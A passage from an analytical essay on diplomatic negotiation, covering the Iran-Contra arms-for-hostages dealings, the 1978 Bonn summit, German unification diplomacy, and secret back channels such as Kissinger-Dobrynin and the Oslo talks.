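| December 1985: offer of better relations without arms | Interest | Little interest | He holds the message back | He refused to pass it on |
| February 1986: delivery of 1,000 TOWs | Releases, if they controlled the captors | Few releases and more requests | Releases only if others chose to act | No releases |
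| May 1986: McFarlane's visit | A private meeting with a senior leader | Bargaining over deliveries | Two versions of the deal | An adviser bargained over two versions of the deal |

None of these events is decisive evidence. Moderates might have lacked control over the captors, and they had good reason to avoid McFarlane, because an earlier Iranian prime minister had lost his job for meeting an American national security adviser. But the first theory fits each row only with an extra explanation like these, while the other two fit without one and could both be true.

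That summer the Americans found what they called the second channel, through a relative of a powerful Iranian official. The relative and his companions already knew about McFarlane's visit and Israel's part in it, and they called Ghorbanifar a "crook". In October they said that they could not obtain the release of all the hostages. Iran received 500 more TOWs on 29 October, and the captors freed David Jacobsen on 2 November. The new contacts were more candid and got a hostage released, but their channel turned out to lead to the same Iranian leaders as the old one.

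By then a rival faction was exposing the dealings. Mehdi Hashemi ran an office that promoted Islamic revolution abroad, and he despised officials he thought less committed, including Rafsanjani. He had connections to Ayatollah Montazeri, Khomeini's chosen heir. Byrne's *Iran-Contra* (2014) recounts that the Iranian authorities arrested Hashemi that autumn, and that his supporters tried to turn people against Rafsanjani by distributing leaflets in Tehran that described the deals. Two Iranians then took the story to a Beirut magazine, which published it on 3 November. Rafsanjani publicly confirmed McFarlane's mission the next day.

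Most accounts attribute the leak to Hashemi's supporters. A 1989 article in the CIA's in-house journal blamed Syria, but Byrne finds that the article relied almost entirely on what seems to be one informant and got the date of Hashemi's arrest wrong. There is strong evidence that Ghorbanifar told Montazeri about the American contacts in at least two letters in July. It is unknown whether Hashemi learned of the deals this way.

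### Misreadings and how to test for them

The Americans believed that Ghorbanifar, a willing contact, could arrange the release of all the hostages. To guard against this mistake, an outside party can ask a contact for a small act that only the real decision-maker could order. It should specify the act and the deadline in advance, choose something that would not happen anyway, and check the result without the contact's help. If an executive claims that an AI company would welcome outside testers, the outside party could ask the executive to get one tester access to a named model by Friday. Before any missiles were shipped to Iran, the Americans could have asked Ghorbanifar to get a particular piece of news about one hostage, or to have a senior official use an agreed phrase in a speech.

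Inside knowledge is not a substitute for such an act. The Iranians in the second channel knew a great deal about McFarlane's visit, but so did Hashemi's supporters, who had no authority over the negotiation and wanted to destroy it.

Peace talks with the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, failed in a similar way. Exiles and others represented its leader, Joseph Kony, at talks in Juba from 2006, but mediators never fully established that these delegates could speak for him, according to Whitfield. The delegates agreed on a complete text, which Kony then refused to sign. He faced arrest warrants from the International Criminal Court, so he might have refused even with better delegates. Asking the delegates to have Kony move a small unit to an agreed place by a set date would have helped show whether they could commit him to anything.

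Another mistake is to treat people who want the same thing as a lasting faction. Iranians of many political views had reason to want missiles during the war with Iraq, so an interest in buying them did not show that someone was a moderate. The Tower Commission saw a contradiction in the American plan, because the United States hoped to build its new relationship with the more moderate people in the Iranian regime but might have to rely on the most radical ones for influence over Hezbollah.

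An outside party can test supposed allies by taking away their shared aim and seeing who remains interested. McFarlane did this in London with a message offering talks without arms. Ghorbanifar refused to deliver it, which should have prompted the Americans to find another messenger and repeat the offer. An outside party can also check whether the supposed allies support each other on a second issue, especially when they have something to lose by it.

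The outside party may also take hardliners' demands at face value when the other side is using them to win concessions. On McFarlane's third day in Tehran, Rafsanjani's adviser reported that the captors demanded, among other things, Israeli withdrawal from the Golan Heights and southern Lebanon and the release of prisoners in Kuwait. McFarlane threatened to leave. Within hours, the adviser said the captors had dropped every demand except the one about the Kuwaiti prisoners. The other demands may have been added as bargaining chips, or the Iranians may have talked the captors out of them, and the Americans couldn't tell which. The demand for the prisoners' release deserved more attention because the captors kept it after McFarlane's threat.

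North used the same technique on the Iranians. In Frankfurt that October he gave them a Bible inscribed by Reagan and described "a very angry debate inside our Government" over whether to accept the Iranian revolution. He said Reagan had prayed about it for a weekend. But North himself had suggested the Bible and the inscription in a memo a few days earlier. The secretaries of state and defence did oppose the arms sales, so Washington was divided, but not over whether to accept the revolution, as North had claimed.

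When a negotiator keeps quoting a hardliner, the outside party can withhold the concession and watch whether the hardliner acts or only protests. It can also offer something that would meet the hardliner's stated objection without benefiting the negotiator. For example, someone who really fears for military secrets should care about secure storage. If the negotiator shows no interest in an offer that would satisfy the hardliner, he probably finds the hardliner useful.

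Similar checks apply when a leader blames others for a broken promise, as Sato did over textiles. The outside party should find out what the leader did to overcome the resistance, such as threatening legislation, dismissing an official or compensating the losers. It should also check whether he has overruled the same people when he wanted something himself. A leader who risked or gave up nothing may still have been unable to deliver, since he may have known that trying would fail, but his excuse is much less credible.

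### Judging the government as a whole

The case for leaving factions out of the analysis is strong, because outsiders often see the allies they hope for and rarely face the consequences of the mistake until later. Reagan maintained that he had sought relations with Iranian moderates. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Tower Commission disputed this, citing his daily questions about the hostages. If freeing the hostages was his priority, the idea of a moderate faction made it easier to justify a trade he had publicly ruled out.

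Negotiators who believe in moderates on the other side can also excuse any failure. If the other side breaks its word, they can blame the radicals and argue that the moderates need another concession to strengthen them. Soon after the failure in Tehran, the Americans delivered the remaining HAWK parts in return for one hostage. White House notes on a draft of the congressional report, filed with Raul's *Declassification of Report* (1987), quote the draft's judgement that "breaches by Iran went unpunished".

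The Americans would have done better to keep count of what Iran did. By the end of May 1986, Iran had received 1,508 TOWs and the captors had released one hostage in return. Applying the January rule would have stopped the sales in February, and no one would have had to decide who in Tehran was a moderate.

This advice is sound when the outside party can check each exchange as it happens, cannot independently test its theories about factions, or cannot recover what it gives away. All three conditions held in the arms sales. The advice is also sound when one leader can overrule every faction, because the factions' opinions then matter only as far as they influence that leader.

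Counting a government's broken promises is less useful when the government cannot do what the outsider wants. After the talks in Tehran, Cave concluded that the captors in Lebanon were independent enough of Iran to keep some hostages until Kuwait freed the prisoners it had convicted of bombing the American embassy there and of other attacks. If he was right, neither rewarding nor punishing Iran could have freed every hostage, and an outsider counting broken promises would not have learned why.

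Iran did have real factions, and Byrne observes that its leaders sometimes struggled to restrain the most radical people among them. The Americans had looked for a faction that might help them and paid too little attention to those that could stop the talks. Hashemi wasn't buying missiles and had no hostages to offer, so anyone who judged Iran only by what its government delivered would have had no reason to notice him before the leaflets appeared.

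## Helping the other side's negotiators win approval at home

Once an outside party knows who could stop an agreement, it can leave the counterpart's leaders to deal with those people, or it can help. *Level II Negotiations* (Sebenius, 2012) collects ways of helping. Its simplest example comes from Dominick Misino, a New York police negotiator. A parole violator with a loaded shotgun had barricaded himself in a Spanish Harlem tenement while 300 to 400 people stood outside. He told Misino that he wanted to surrender but couldn't, because he would look weak. Misino offered to make it look as if the police had used force. The man put down his gun, let Misino handcuff him and cooperated until they reached the street, where he started screaming. The crowd chanted his name, and two blocks away he thanked Misino.

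Misino gave up nothing that mattered to the police. The man already accepted the terms, and only the crowd's opinion stood in the way. Sebenius argues that the other side can sometimes do something about a leader's critics that the leader can't. In most advice on negotiation, each leader manages his own critics by pressing for better terms and then persuading them to accept the result.

### Kinds of help and the obstacles they remove

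The table sorts the kinds of help that Sebenius describes by the internal obstacle each can remove.

| What the outside party does | Internal obstacle |
|---|---|
| Changes the terms, for example by compensating losers | A group that can block the deal would lose by it |
| Changes the form, for example by giving a personal pledge | Acceptable terms look like a defeat |
| Makes the bargaining visibly long and hard | People suspect that their negotiator gave in too easily |
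| Avoids boasting in public | Opponents could quote the boast as proof of surrender |
| Supplies a defensible account of the deal | The leader has no good answer to critics |
| Stays calm when the other negotiator takes a hard line for an audience at home | A quarrel would make it harder for that negotiator to retreat |
| Applies pressure that insiders have asked for | The deal's supporters are too few to win alone |
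| Plans with the other negotiators against their opponents (rare) | Opponents would attack before the leader could prepare |

The familiar method is to compensate opponents, as with the secure storage that won over the military in the inspection example. Changing the form of an agreement can require giving up much less. Sebenius takes an example from William Ury, a writer on negotiation. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, his personal pledge that the United States would not invade Cuba. In Ury's account, Kennedy had no intention of invading, so the promise was easy to make, and it let Khrushchev tell the communist world that his missiles had served their purpose.

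Ury also advises negotiators to draft the speech in which their counterpart would defend the deal at home. They should list the audiences, the likely attacks ("What exactly did you give up and why?") and the best replies. If nobody can write a convincing speech, the deal probably isn't ready.

A labour negotiator told Sebenius about an extreme case of visible bargaining. He and the other side's negotiator knew from the start what terms were possible, but union members would have distrusted a quick settlement. So the two shut themselves in a room from mid-afternoon until the early hours. They ate well, drank, told old stories and occasionally made angry noises for the people outside to hear.

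Outside pressure is harder to judge from abroad, because it may annoy the people it is meant to persuade. In the 1990s Stuart Eizenstat negotiated with Germany for the United States over compensation for people whom the Nazis and German firms had used as slave labourers. His German counterpart, Otto Lambsdorff, whom he had known for about 25 years, told him that the companies were not offering enough and suggested that President Clinton write to the German chancellor. Eizenstat said the letter helped to obtain a lot of money.

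### The Bonn summit of 1978

*Reverberation* occurs when outside pressure or statements shift opinion and alliances inside the counterpart, for or against a deal. Putnam built his theory around a case where this seems to have worked in three countries at once. In the late 1970s, while the world economy was still recovering from the first oil shock, the Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to act as "locomotives" by stimulating their economies. The Germans and Japanese objected that careful countries should not have to rescue spendthrifts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt complained about America's oil imports and the falling dollar.

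The leaders traded commitments at Bonn. Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of German national output, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Carter promised to end government control of American oil prices by the end of 1980, which would discourage consumption. Their governments carried out nearly all of the package.

In early 1978, with an election coming in 1980, officials in Germany's Chancellor's Office and Economics Ministry argued privately for more stimulus, as did people in the unions and in Schmidt's own Social Democratic party. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in Schmidt's coalition, business and the banks opposed it, the central bank most of all. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end. According to Putnam, only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he wanted.

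Japan's trade and planning ministries, some business interests and a few politicians used American demands in the same way against the Ministry of Finance. A disgruntled Finance Ministry official attributed the outcome 70 per cent to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed the split was fifty-fifty.

Carter's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, but his closest political aides opposed them, and Congress had refused under three presidents to let price controls on oil be lifted. Before the summit Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn, and he later explained his political problems to Schmidt at length in private. He convinced Schmidt that he could not lift the controls immediately but could do it by 1981, so Schmidt knew what was worth asking for. In April 1979 Carter decided to free prices gradually by administrative action, with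 prices due to reach world levels by October 1981. That was later than he had promised and safely after the 1980 election.

Putnam gives two reasons why foreign opinion might change minds at home. Offending foreigners can do harm, especially to banks and companies that do business abroad. People are also often unsure which policy is right, and outsiders can persuade them. One reluctant German said he had changed his mind because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, supported the plan. Dieter Hiss, who prepared the summit for Schmidt and favoured the stimulus himself, later wrote that a summit could give a blocked minority the few extra supporters it needed.

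It is less certain that Schmidt secretly wanted the stimulus. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Bonn Summit and the road to globalisation* describes Carter and the British prime minister, James Callaghan, overcoming his resistance. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, an American embassy report from early 1978, records that Schmidt called his existing programme the most anyone could expect. He also said the public deficit was the highest since Hitler's time and complained about New York Times articles urging Germany to do more. He would have said all this whether he really objected or wanted others to push him, so the telegram doesn't show which reading is right.

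Germann (2013), a doctoral thesis, argues that German policymakers used their financial power to resist expansionary policies abroad and to commit the United States to monetary and fiscal discipline. If so, Schmidt may have agreed to the stimulus at Bonn in exchange for Carter's promises. Germany also had domestic reasons for stimulus. Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure* reported that the economy had grown by 2.4 per cent in 1977, after Schmidt had assured other leaders that it would grow by 5, and that 1.2 million people were out of work. Germany might have spent more anyway, though perhaps later and on a smaller scale.

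The American part of the story has better support. Supporters and opponents of decontrol inside the administration both said afterwards that the promise at Bonn was central to their debate in the winter of 1978–79 and helped to decide it. Putnam concedes that his larger claim, that none of the three governments would have acted as it did without the summit, is hard to establish.

### German unification and the contact with Tarasenko

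Supporters of the Bonn policies could use foreign demands openly because the demands came from allies. In 1990, by contrast, the United States was trying to help the leaders of a country that had been its main adversary for forty years.

After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, West Germany and the United States wanted a united Germany in NATO, the Western military alliance. The Soviet Union could have obstructed this because it had about 380,000 soldiers in East Germany and legal rights there as one of the victors of World War II. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, faced critics in the party, the army and the KGB who thought they were conceding too much.

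The American help began when President George H. W. Bush declined to celebrate the fall of the Berlin Wall, for which American reporters criticised him. He told his staff that he wanted no gloating because they still had business to do with Gorbachev. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NATO Expansion* quotes Bush as telling Gorbachev at Malta that December, "I have not jumped up and down on the Berlin Wall."

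In May 1990 Secretary of State James Baker brought nine assurances to Moscow. Robert Zoellick, Baker's counsellor, who helped design the policy, lists them in *Two Plus Four* (2000). Germany would renounce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and settle its borders. Soviet troops would have a transition period to leave, and for a time no NATO forces would enter the former East Germany. NATO would revise its strategy. Further talks would cover conventional forces across Europe, and talks on short-range nuclear weapons would start sooner. The European security conference to which both blocs belonged would become stronger, and Germany would seek economic ties that helped Gorbachev's reforms.

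The West had already made each of these offers individually, but Zoellick and Dennis Ross, another of Baker's aides, suspected that Soviet officials had missed them. Baker wrote in his memoirs that the package was meant to give Gorbachev "a domestic explanation".

At a summit in Washington soon afterwards, Gorbachev agreed that a united Germany could choose its own alliance, which in practice meant NATO. Weeks later, in Berlin, Shevardnadze read out a long and confrontational statement that took this back. Baker answered firmly but did not force the issue. He sent Ross to see Sergei Tarasenko, Shevardnadze's closest assistant, and Ross told Tarasenko, "This is a total reversal."

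According to Ross, Tarasenko explained that Shevardnadze had to present a text from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and that nobody could change it until the Communist Party Congress ended that summer. Baker concluded that Shevardnadze did not believe the speech he had read. If Baker had treated it as Soviet policy and hit back, he might have strengthened the people who wrote it.

Ross and Zoellick had known Tarasenko since 1989. He told them about the arguments in Moscow and how American and German positions affected those arguments. When Shevardnadze publicly contradicted what he had told Baker, they warned Tarasenko that Shevardnadze was risking Baker's trust. Tarasenko passed the warning on, and Shevardnadze would explain himself to Baker. Ross also checked with Tarasenko before meetings so that neither side would surprise the other.

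One Soviet document gives some support to this account of a minister acting under instructions. The National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990) records that the Politburo approved directives for Shevardnadze's talks with Baker in Moscow that May. Shevardnadze and the heads of the KGB and the defence ministry had signed the covering note. The directives were for an earlier meeting, so they don't confirm what Tarasenko said about Berlin.

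Baker's team then prepared a declaration for NATO's London summit in early July, which would fall during the Party Congress. It presented NATO as a changing and more political alliance, and at twenty-two paragraphs it was short enough to make an impression in Moscow. Baker feared that officials would leak or weaken it, so Bush sent it to the other NATO leaders only days before the summit and let only leaders and foreign ministers negotiate over it.

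Baker also gave Shevardnadze advance notice of the declaration. In his memoirs, which Sebenius quotes, Baker says he sent Shevardnadze a draft, whereas Zoellick remembered "a general description" of some of the proposals. The difference matters because NATO's members had not yet agreed to the text. In both versions, Shevardnadze had time to prepare. He told Baker that the notice would let him preempt opponents such as Marshal Akhromeyev by welcoming the declaration on the day it appeared, which he did. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Moscow also invited NATO's secretary general for talks. Later in July, Gorbachev and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed on the main terms of unification within NATO.

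### How much the American help mattered

Shevardnadze told Baker afterwards that without the London declaration "it would have been a very difficult thing" to take the decisions on Germany. This is the most direct testimony for the American account, but it comes from Baker's memoirs, and Shevardnadze had reasons to be gracious because he still needed Baker. Sebenius draws heavily on the recollections of Baker, Ross and Zoellick, who were judging their own work.

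The strongest version of their story can't be right, because Gorbachev made the concession before the declaration that supposedly produced it. The National Security Archive (2020) concludes from declassified records that he had "effectively acquiesced" at the Washington summit, about a month before the declaration. According to a British telegram about a 6 June meeting, catalogued in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Germany*, Baker and the West German foreign minister already thought the Soviet position on NATO was softening. The declaration might still have helped Gorbachev stand by the concession.

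Even that is difficult to show. If the Berlin text was frozen only until the Congress ended, Shevardnadze could have dropped it then even without NATO's help. Gorbachev also came out of the Congress stronger, as Zoellick himself notes. The declaration, the Congress and the bargaining with Kohl all fell within a few weeks, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

In *German Unification from the Soviet (Russian) Perspective*, the historian Vladislav Zubok draws on Gorbachev's archive and the notes of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. He finds no sign that opponents put Gorbachev's position in real danger between the winter of 1989 and the spring of 1990. Party officials had spent their careers obeying the general secretary, and Gorbachev made foreign policy with a handful of advisers. On 3 May 1990 he threatened to abandon arms control talks to keep a united Germany out of NATO. The defence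 minister and the KGB chief had endorsed a milder position, but they accepted his tougher one without argument.

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, was more pessimistic. In a cable of 11 May, published by the National Security Archive, he described a crisis of power and called Gorbachev "less a man in control and more an embattled leader". Both accounts can be right, since Gorbachev may have been losing control of the country while his colleagues still left diplomacy to him. But Zubok also dates the backlash over the loss of East Germany to that spring, so his evidence is weakest for June and July, when Baker's team gave its most unusual help.

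The Soviet need for money is the strongest rival explanation. The Soviet economy was practically bankrupt by early 1990. The day after Gorbachev's threat, Chernyaev warned him that it was too risky, above all economically. By 8 May Moscow had asked Bonn for a large loan. Events in East Germany also put pressure on the Soviets, because people there wanted unification whatever the diplomats did. Ross wrote that the Americans also took other actions meant to convince Moscow that resistance would be futile.

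Zubok thinks the outcome ultimately depended on Gorbachev, who disliked confrontation, had renounced force and cared more about joining Europe than about East Germany. Zubok suspects that a Soviet government that had consistently demanded binding guarantees might have won some, because British and French leaders were uneasy. If Zubok is right, the Americans helped Gorbachev defend a worse deal than he could have had.

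Yet Zubok credits Bush's manner with letting Gorbachev concede without looking like an American pawn. He adds that persuasion worked so well because Gorbachev's circle, isolated at home, had come to see Western officials as friends. Such a relationship is rare, which limits what other negotiators can learn from the case. The help probably made the agreement quicker to reach and easier to defend, but it is unlikely to have determined whether the two sides reached one.

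### When help backfires

Foreign pressure can also provoke a backlash, which Putnam called negative reverberation. He thought this was probably less common than the helpful kind, because foreigners tend to hold back when they expect to do harm. He also expected it to happen more often when the public sees the source of the pressure as an adversary. He based both claims on reasoning, not a count of cases. If he is right that foreigners hold back, the cases we can observe make outside pressure look safer than it is.

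In Iran, Mehdi Hashemi's supporters could damage Rafsanjani just by revealing that his side was dealing with Americans. Sebenius describes a milder case from the Geneva Accord, an unofficial attempt to draft an Israeli-Palestinian peace agreement. To show Israelis that the talks were making progress, an Israeli participant said that the Palestinians had given up the right of return, the claim of refugees to go back to their former homes. Palestinians heard this too, denials followed almost at once, and the plan lost support.

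Tarasenko ran a similar risk. Zubok remarks that if Western officials had been as candid with Moscow as Gorbachev's circle was with them, their candor would have qualified as treason. An outside party can end such a contact's career by praising him by name or showing that it has read his government's internal arguments. It is safer to offer something that anyone on the other side could welcome, as NATO did in London, and let the contact decide whether to mention it.

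A negotiator's efforts to win support in the other country can also divide the people they are meant to persuade. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund wanted Italy to adopt an austerity programme that the unions and the left opposed. The Fund's negotiator consulted them directly and redesigned the proposal around long-term investment and recovery. The Communist party supported the new version at first, but that support collapsed after a split between the party's moderates and its doctrinaire members. Putnam notes a rival account by Luigi Spaventa, who says the unions and Communists had favoured austerity all along and found the Fund's demands useful in dealing with their own members.

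A leader who depends on outside help may also lose office. Shevardnadze resigned in December 1990, and Gorbachev's opponents attempted a coup in August 1991. Strobe Talbott, later an American deputy secretary of state, thought Bush and Baker had neglected the disruption that quick unification would cause. Zoellick replied that Gorbachev fell because of the chaos he had unleashed at home. The settlement stayed in force after both men left office because the governments had already signed it in September 1990.

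Western leaders' spoken statements to Gorbachev's government left more room for dispute. West Germany's foreign minister began giving public assurances about NATO in January 1990, and according to the briefing that Nuclear Watch New Mexico republished, Soviet leaders were "led to believe" that the alliance would not expand eastwards. Zoellick denies that any such promise was made and points out that neither the nine assurances nor the final treaty contains one. An account of a deal that satisfies a party congress may look naive a few years later if the most important promise in it was never written down.

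The remaining danger is to the public. Putnam observed that negotiators often collude, because each wants the other to get the deal approved. Each also gains if the other is popular, since a popular leader can win approval for a wider range of deals. So they praise each other and hold summits that produce more publicity than policy. A leader can also use a foreign demand to get a policy he could not have won at home, as Putnam believed Schmidt did. One of Schmidt's aides privately described his appeal to a summit statement as "not intellectually valid, but politically useful".

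Sebenius says the conditions under which such help works still need systematic study, and that it has to be legitimate as well as effective. His own examples differ in how legitimate they are. Soviet opponents of German unification could read the London declaration and argue with it, and Baker had hidden from them only that Shevardnadze knew about it in advance. The crowd in Harlem had no stake in whether the police used force. But the union members were deciding on their own contract, and the noises from the locked room misled them about how hard their negotiator had fought for it. Sebenius says the terms were the same as they would have been anyway, but the members had only the negotiators' word for that.

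## Secret channels to the leadership and conflicts between channels

In a back channel, leaders hide the fact that they are negotiating, often from their own ministers and official delegations as well as from the public. Wanis-St. John (2006) studied such talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in *Back-Channel Negotiation* and interviewed participants. He found that secret negotiators often reached agreement where official delegations had failed, but that their agreements were hard to carry out.

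### How a back channel starts and ends

Some leaders open a back channel by sending a person they trust, as Nixon did with Kissinger. Others approve a contact that somebody else began. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, began meeting Nelson Mandela, then a prisoner. Coetsee told President P. W. Botha only later, and Botha authorised the talks but insisted on keeping them from other ministers at first.

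A back channel can also be a brief private conversation away from official talks. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, repeats a NASA procurement officer's story about a deadlocked contract negotiation. The company's negotiator invited his government counterpart out for coffee, but they went to the government official's office instead. The official suggested a figure, and the company's negotiator replied, "I think I can sell that figure to my people."

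A secret envoy's authority comes from the leader, so the other side needs to know how close the envoy is to the leader. According to Wanis-St. John, all the secret Israeli and Palestinian negotiators from 1993 to 2000 were closer to their leaders than the official negotiators were, and had more freedom. But an envoy can easily claim to be close to a leader. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to check whether the PLO's representative was accurately conveying the views of its chairman, Yasser Arafat.

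If the envoys agree, someone has to bring the result into the official process. The company's negotiator only had to persuade his team. Leaders can exchange letters on the main principles and leave the details to official delegations, or they can publish a finished text. Until then, the official talks may serve as cover for the secret ones. *Back Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2016) cites an earlier book by Zartman and Berman that described official talks as a screen for concessions and a way to sound out the other side before making a secret offer.

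### What secrecy makes possible

Secrecy lets enemies talk without first meeting each other's conditions. Governments often refuse to negotiate until the other side stops fighting or disarms, and may refuse to recognise it at all. In December 1992 Israel deported 415 activists from the Islamist movement Hamas, and the Palestinians walked out of the official talks in Washington and stayed away until April. Secret talks in Norway began in January and continued during the walkout.

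Negotiators can also explore ideas that they could not mention in public, because fewer people are in the room and either side can usually withdraw a proposal. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped arrange the Oslo talks, estimated that the delegates in Washington spent almost all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90 per cent of theirs negotiating. He was comparing his own project with a rival one, so his figures are best read as an impression.

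Finally, secrecy keeps opponents from organising against the talks and lets a leader try for an agreement without being blamed for a public failure. This protection ends once the talks become known. Keeping them secret also means excluding people, some of whom may understand the subject better than the envoys or have to carry out any agreement.

### Kissinger and Dobrynin

By the end of 1970 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were stuck. The Soviet Union wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The United States also wanted to restrain the rapid growth of the Soviet offensive missile force. Gerard Smith led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one.

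In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan use Nixon's secret tape recordings to follow what happened next. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviets froze construction of new land-based intercontinental missiles while talks on offensive weapons continued. He proposed that Nixon and the Soviet leadership exchange letters on this framework and that the official delegations work out the rest. Dobrynin reported agreement in principle in February, but Moscow did not accept the basic terms until late April.

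Nixon and Kissinger hid all this from Smith, Secretary of State William Rogers and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird. Kissinger later blamed pressure from Congress, leaks and "bureaucratic indiscipline" for moving negotiations into the White House. The tapes show that Nixon was also motivated by fear that Rogers and Smith would get the credit for an agreement, and that he suspected Kissinger's position on SALT was largely due to his rivalry with Rogers.

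Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, knew more about American policy than Rogers, the secretary of state. *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador* (Burr 2007) introduced the channel's records, which the two governments eventually published together. The National Security Archive notes that they include Kissinger's briefing to Dobrynin on what he should and should not tell Rogers.

Smith's delegation returned to the talks in Vienna on 15 March without knowing that the president had made a proposal to the Soviet leadership. On 4 May Semenov suggested to Smith over dinner that an ABM agreement might be combined with some restraint on land-based missiles. On a boat trip the next Sunday, Semenov talked for five hours and gave details. Smith reported this to Washington as a new Soviet offer.

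Semenov's suggestion closely resembled Kissinger's own proposal. On 11 May Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin to complain, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the call reproduces the transcript. Smith was expecting instructions for a reply, and Kissinger could not tell him that the suggestion was not the Soviet position, because "no one knows I have talked with you". Kissinger said Nixon would suspect Moscow of trying to bypass him. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and that this was "just a delegation fishing". He kept asking whether Semenov had made a formal proposal or had only been talking. Kissinger had no text from the boat, so he couldn't prove it was a proposal.

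Dobrynin said the Soviet delegation knew nothing about the secret talks either. If so, Semenov may have arrived at similar terms by chance. But Moscow could read the reports from both channels, and may have been testing whether Smith would settle for less than Kissinger.

### The announcement and its gaps

Kissinger told Smith about the channel over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the two governments were due to announce their understanding. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Smith recorded that he thought the result was good but the drafting imprecise. He also thought the announcement weakened the American bargaining position by assuming there would be an ABM agreement. Kissinger offered to try one correction but said he had no room for others. Smith said he could take no responsibility for the drafting.

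Nixon told Rogers the news that morning. As evidence that he had consulted Rogers, Nixon cited a vague remark he had made to him three months earlier about "writing a letter or something". Rogers was clearly upset, according to the diary of Nixon's chief of staff. Rogers said he didn't need to be involved, "but I do have to be informed".

In the announcement, the governments promised to concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with" concluding it, to agree on "certain measures" limiting offensive weapons. This settled the main dispute by linking limits on defensive and offensive weapons. The governments had not decided how many ABM sites each side could have, which offensive weapons the freeze would cover, or when it would start and end.

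The order of the talks on the ABM agreement and the freeze was also unclear. Kissinger had asked Dobrynin to add the word "simultaneously" to the Soviet letter. Dobrynin answered that the idea was implicit and that going back to the Politburo would cause delay, so Kissinger settled for putting the American interpretation on record. Within days, the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would discuss the freeze only after the ABM agreement was fully negotiated, although the two sides could then conclude both together. Kissinger saw this as a trick, but the letter's wording allowed it, and Smith had noted at breakfast that the order was "not clear".

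Kissinger told Smith that only a highly secretive process could have produced the result. That is doubtful, since Semenov had been describing similar terms to Smith. But Moscow had been considering Nixon's proposal since January, and Semenov's hints may have resulted from it. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* also credits the channel with agreements on access to Berlin and on Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972.

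### The trouble over submarine-launched missiles

In January 1971 Kissinger proposed a freeze on land-based missiles and left submarine-launched missiles for a later American proposal. When Washington pressed to include the submarine missiles, Soviet officials treated this as an extra demand. Dobrynin expected great difficulty in persuading Moscow, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on one of his meetings with Kissinger. He remarked that the American submarine programme seemed timed to begin just after any freeze expired. In another conversation that the State Department published, he asked why Washington wanted to limit submarine missiles when it was starting a new sea-based programme.

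Semenov made a similar objection in April 1972. In a message in the State Department collection, Smith reported that Semenov considered the freeze on land-based missiles a very significant offer from a "great land power" and called the condition about submarines "artificial". Smith also assured him, with Washington's authorization, that the White House was not holding back part of the agreement for the summit. Later that month, Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow. State Department editors found that the messages between Smith and Kissinger often show "a dialogue of miscommunication".

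The two sides were by then discussing a Soviet limit of 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines. The Soviets would have to scrap older weapons for each new submarine above a starting number. If that number was 48, they would have to scrap weapons for 14 submarines. If it was 41 to 43, which Kissinger considered accurate, they would have to do so for 19 to 21.

The governments were still arguing about this in the last week. In a wire of 19 May, Kissinger (1972) told Smith that Moscow had complained through the president's special channel that the American delegation was too slow, and that Nixon wanted a final agreement by the 24th. Two days later, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972), Kissinger rejected a starting number of 48 if it covered only the newest submarines, because Congress would need to see some older ones retired.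 Smith gave hurried advice on how to count the older submarines, and admitted that it was easier to state his conditions than to draft a provision that anyone could explain logically.

Nixon signed the agreements on 26 May. A clear decision about submarines in January 1971 might have spared Smith this scramble, but it might also have led Moscow to reject the whole framework. Members of the delegation had different views of the channel. General Royal Allison considered it dangerous and personally offensive, according to GBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. In GBH's *Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987* (1987), Nitze described back channels as useful but criticised Kissinger's negotiations in the final days.

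### The Oslo talks

Kissinger and Dobrynin left the details to official delegations, but the Israelis and Palestinians who met secretly in Norway in 1993 wrote the agreement themselves. The official talks, which had begun in 1991 and excluded the PLO at Israel's insistence, had produced no agreement.

Israel and the PLO held twelve rounds of secret talks in Norway. In the first five, two Israeli professors in close touch with members of their government met PLO officials. Israel could have disowned the professors if the talks had leaked. Once the talks looked promising, Israeli officials took over the delegation for the remaining seven rounds. By August the two sides had finished a Declaration of Principles and letters of mutual recognition, which they made public that September at the White House.

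Many people whose cooperation the agreement required learned of it only when it was complete. The negotiators had left out Israel's military and West Bank Palestinians. They had also postponed the hardest questions, including borders, refugees, Jerusalem and the Israeli settlements. Pruitt thinks that including West Bank Palestinians would probably have forced the negotiators to address the settlements. He concedes that the talks would then have taken longer and might have failed.

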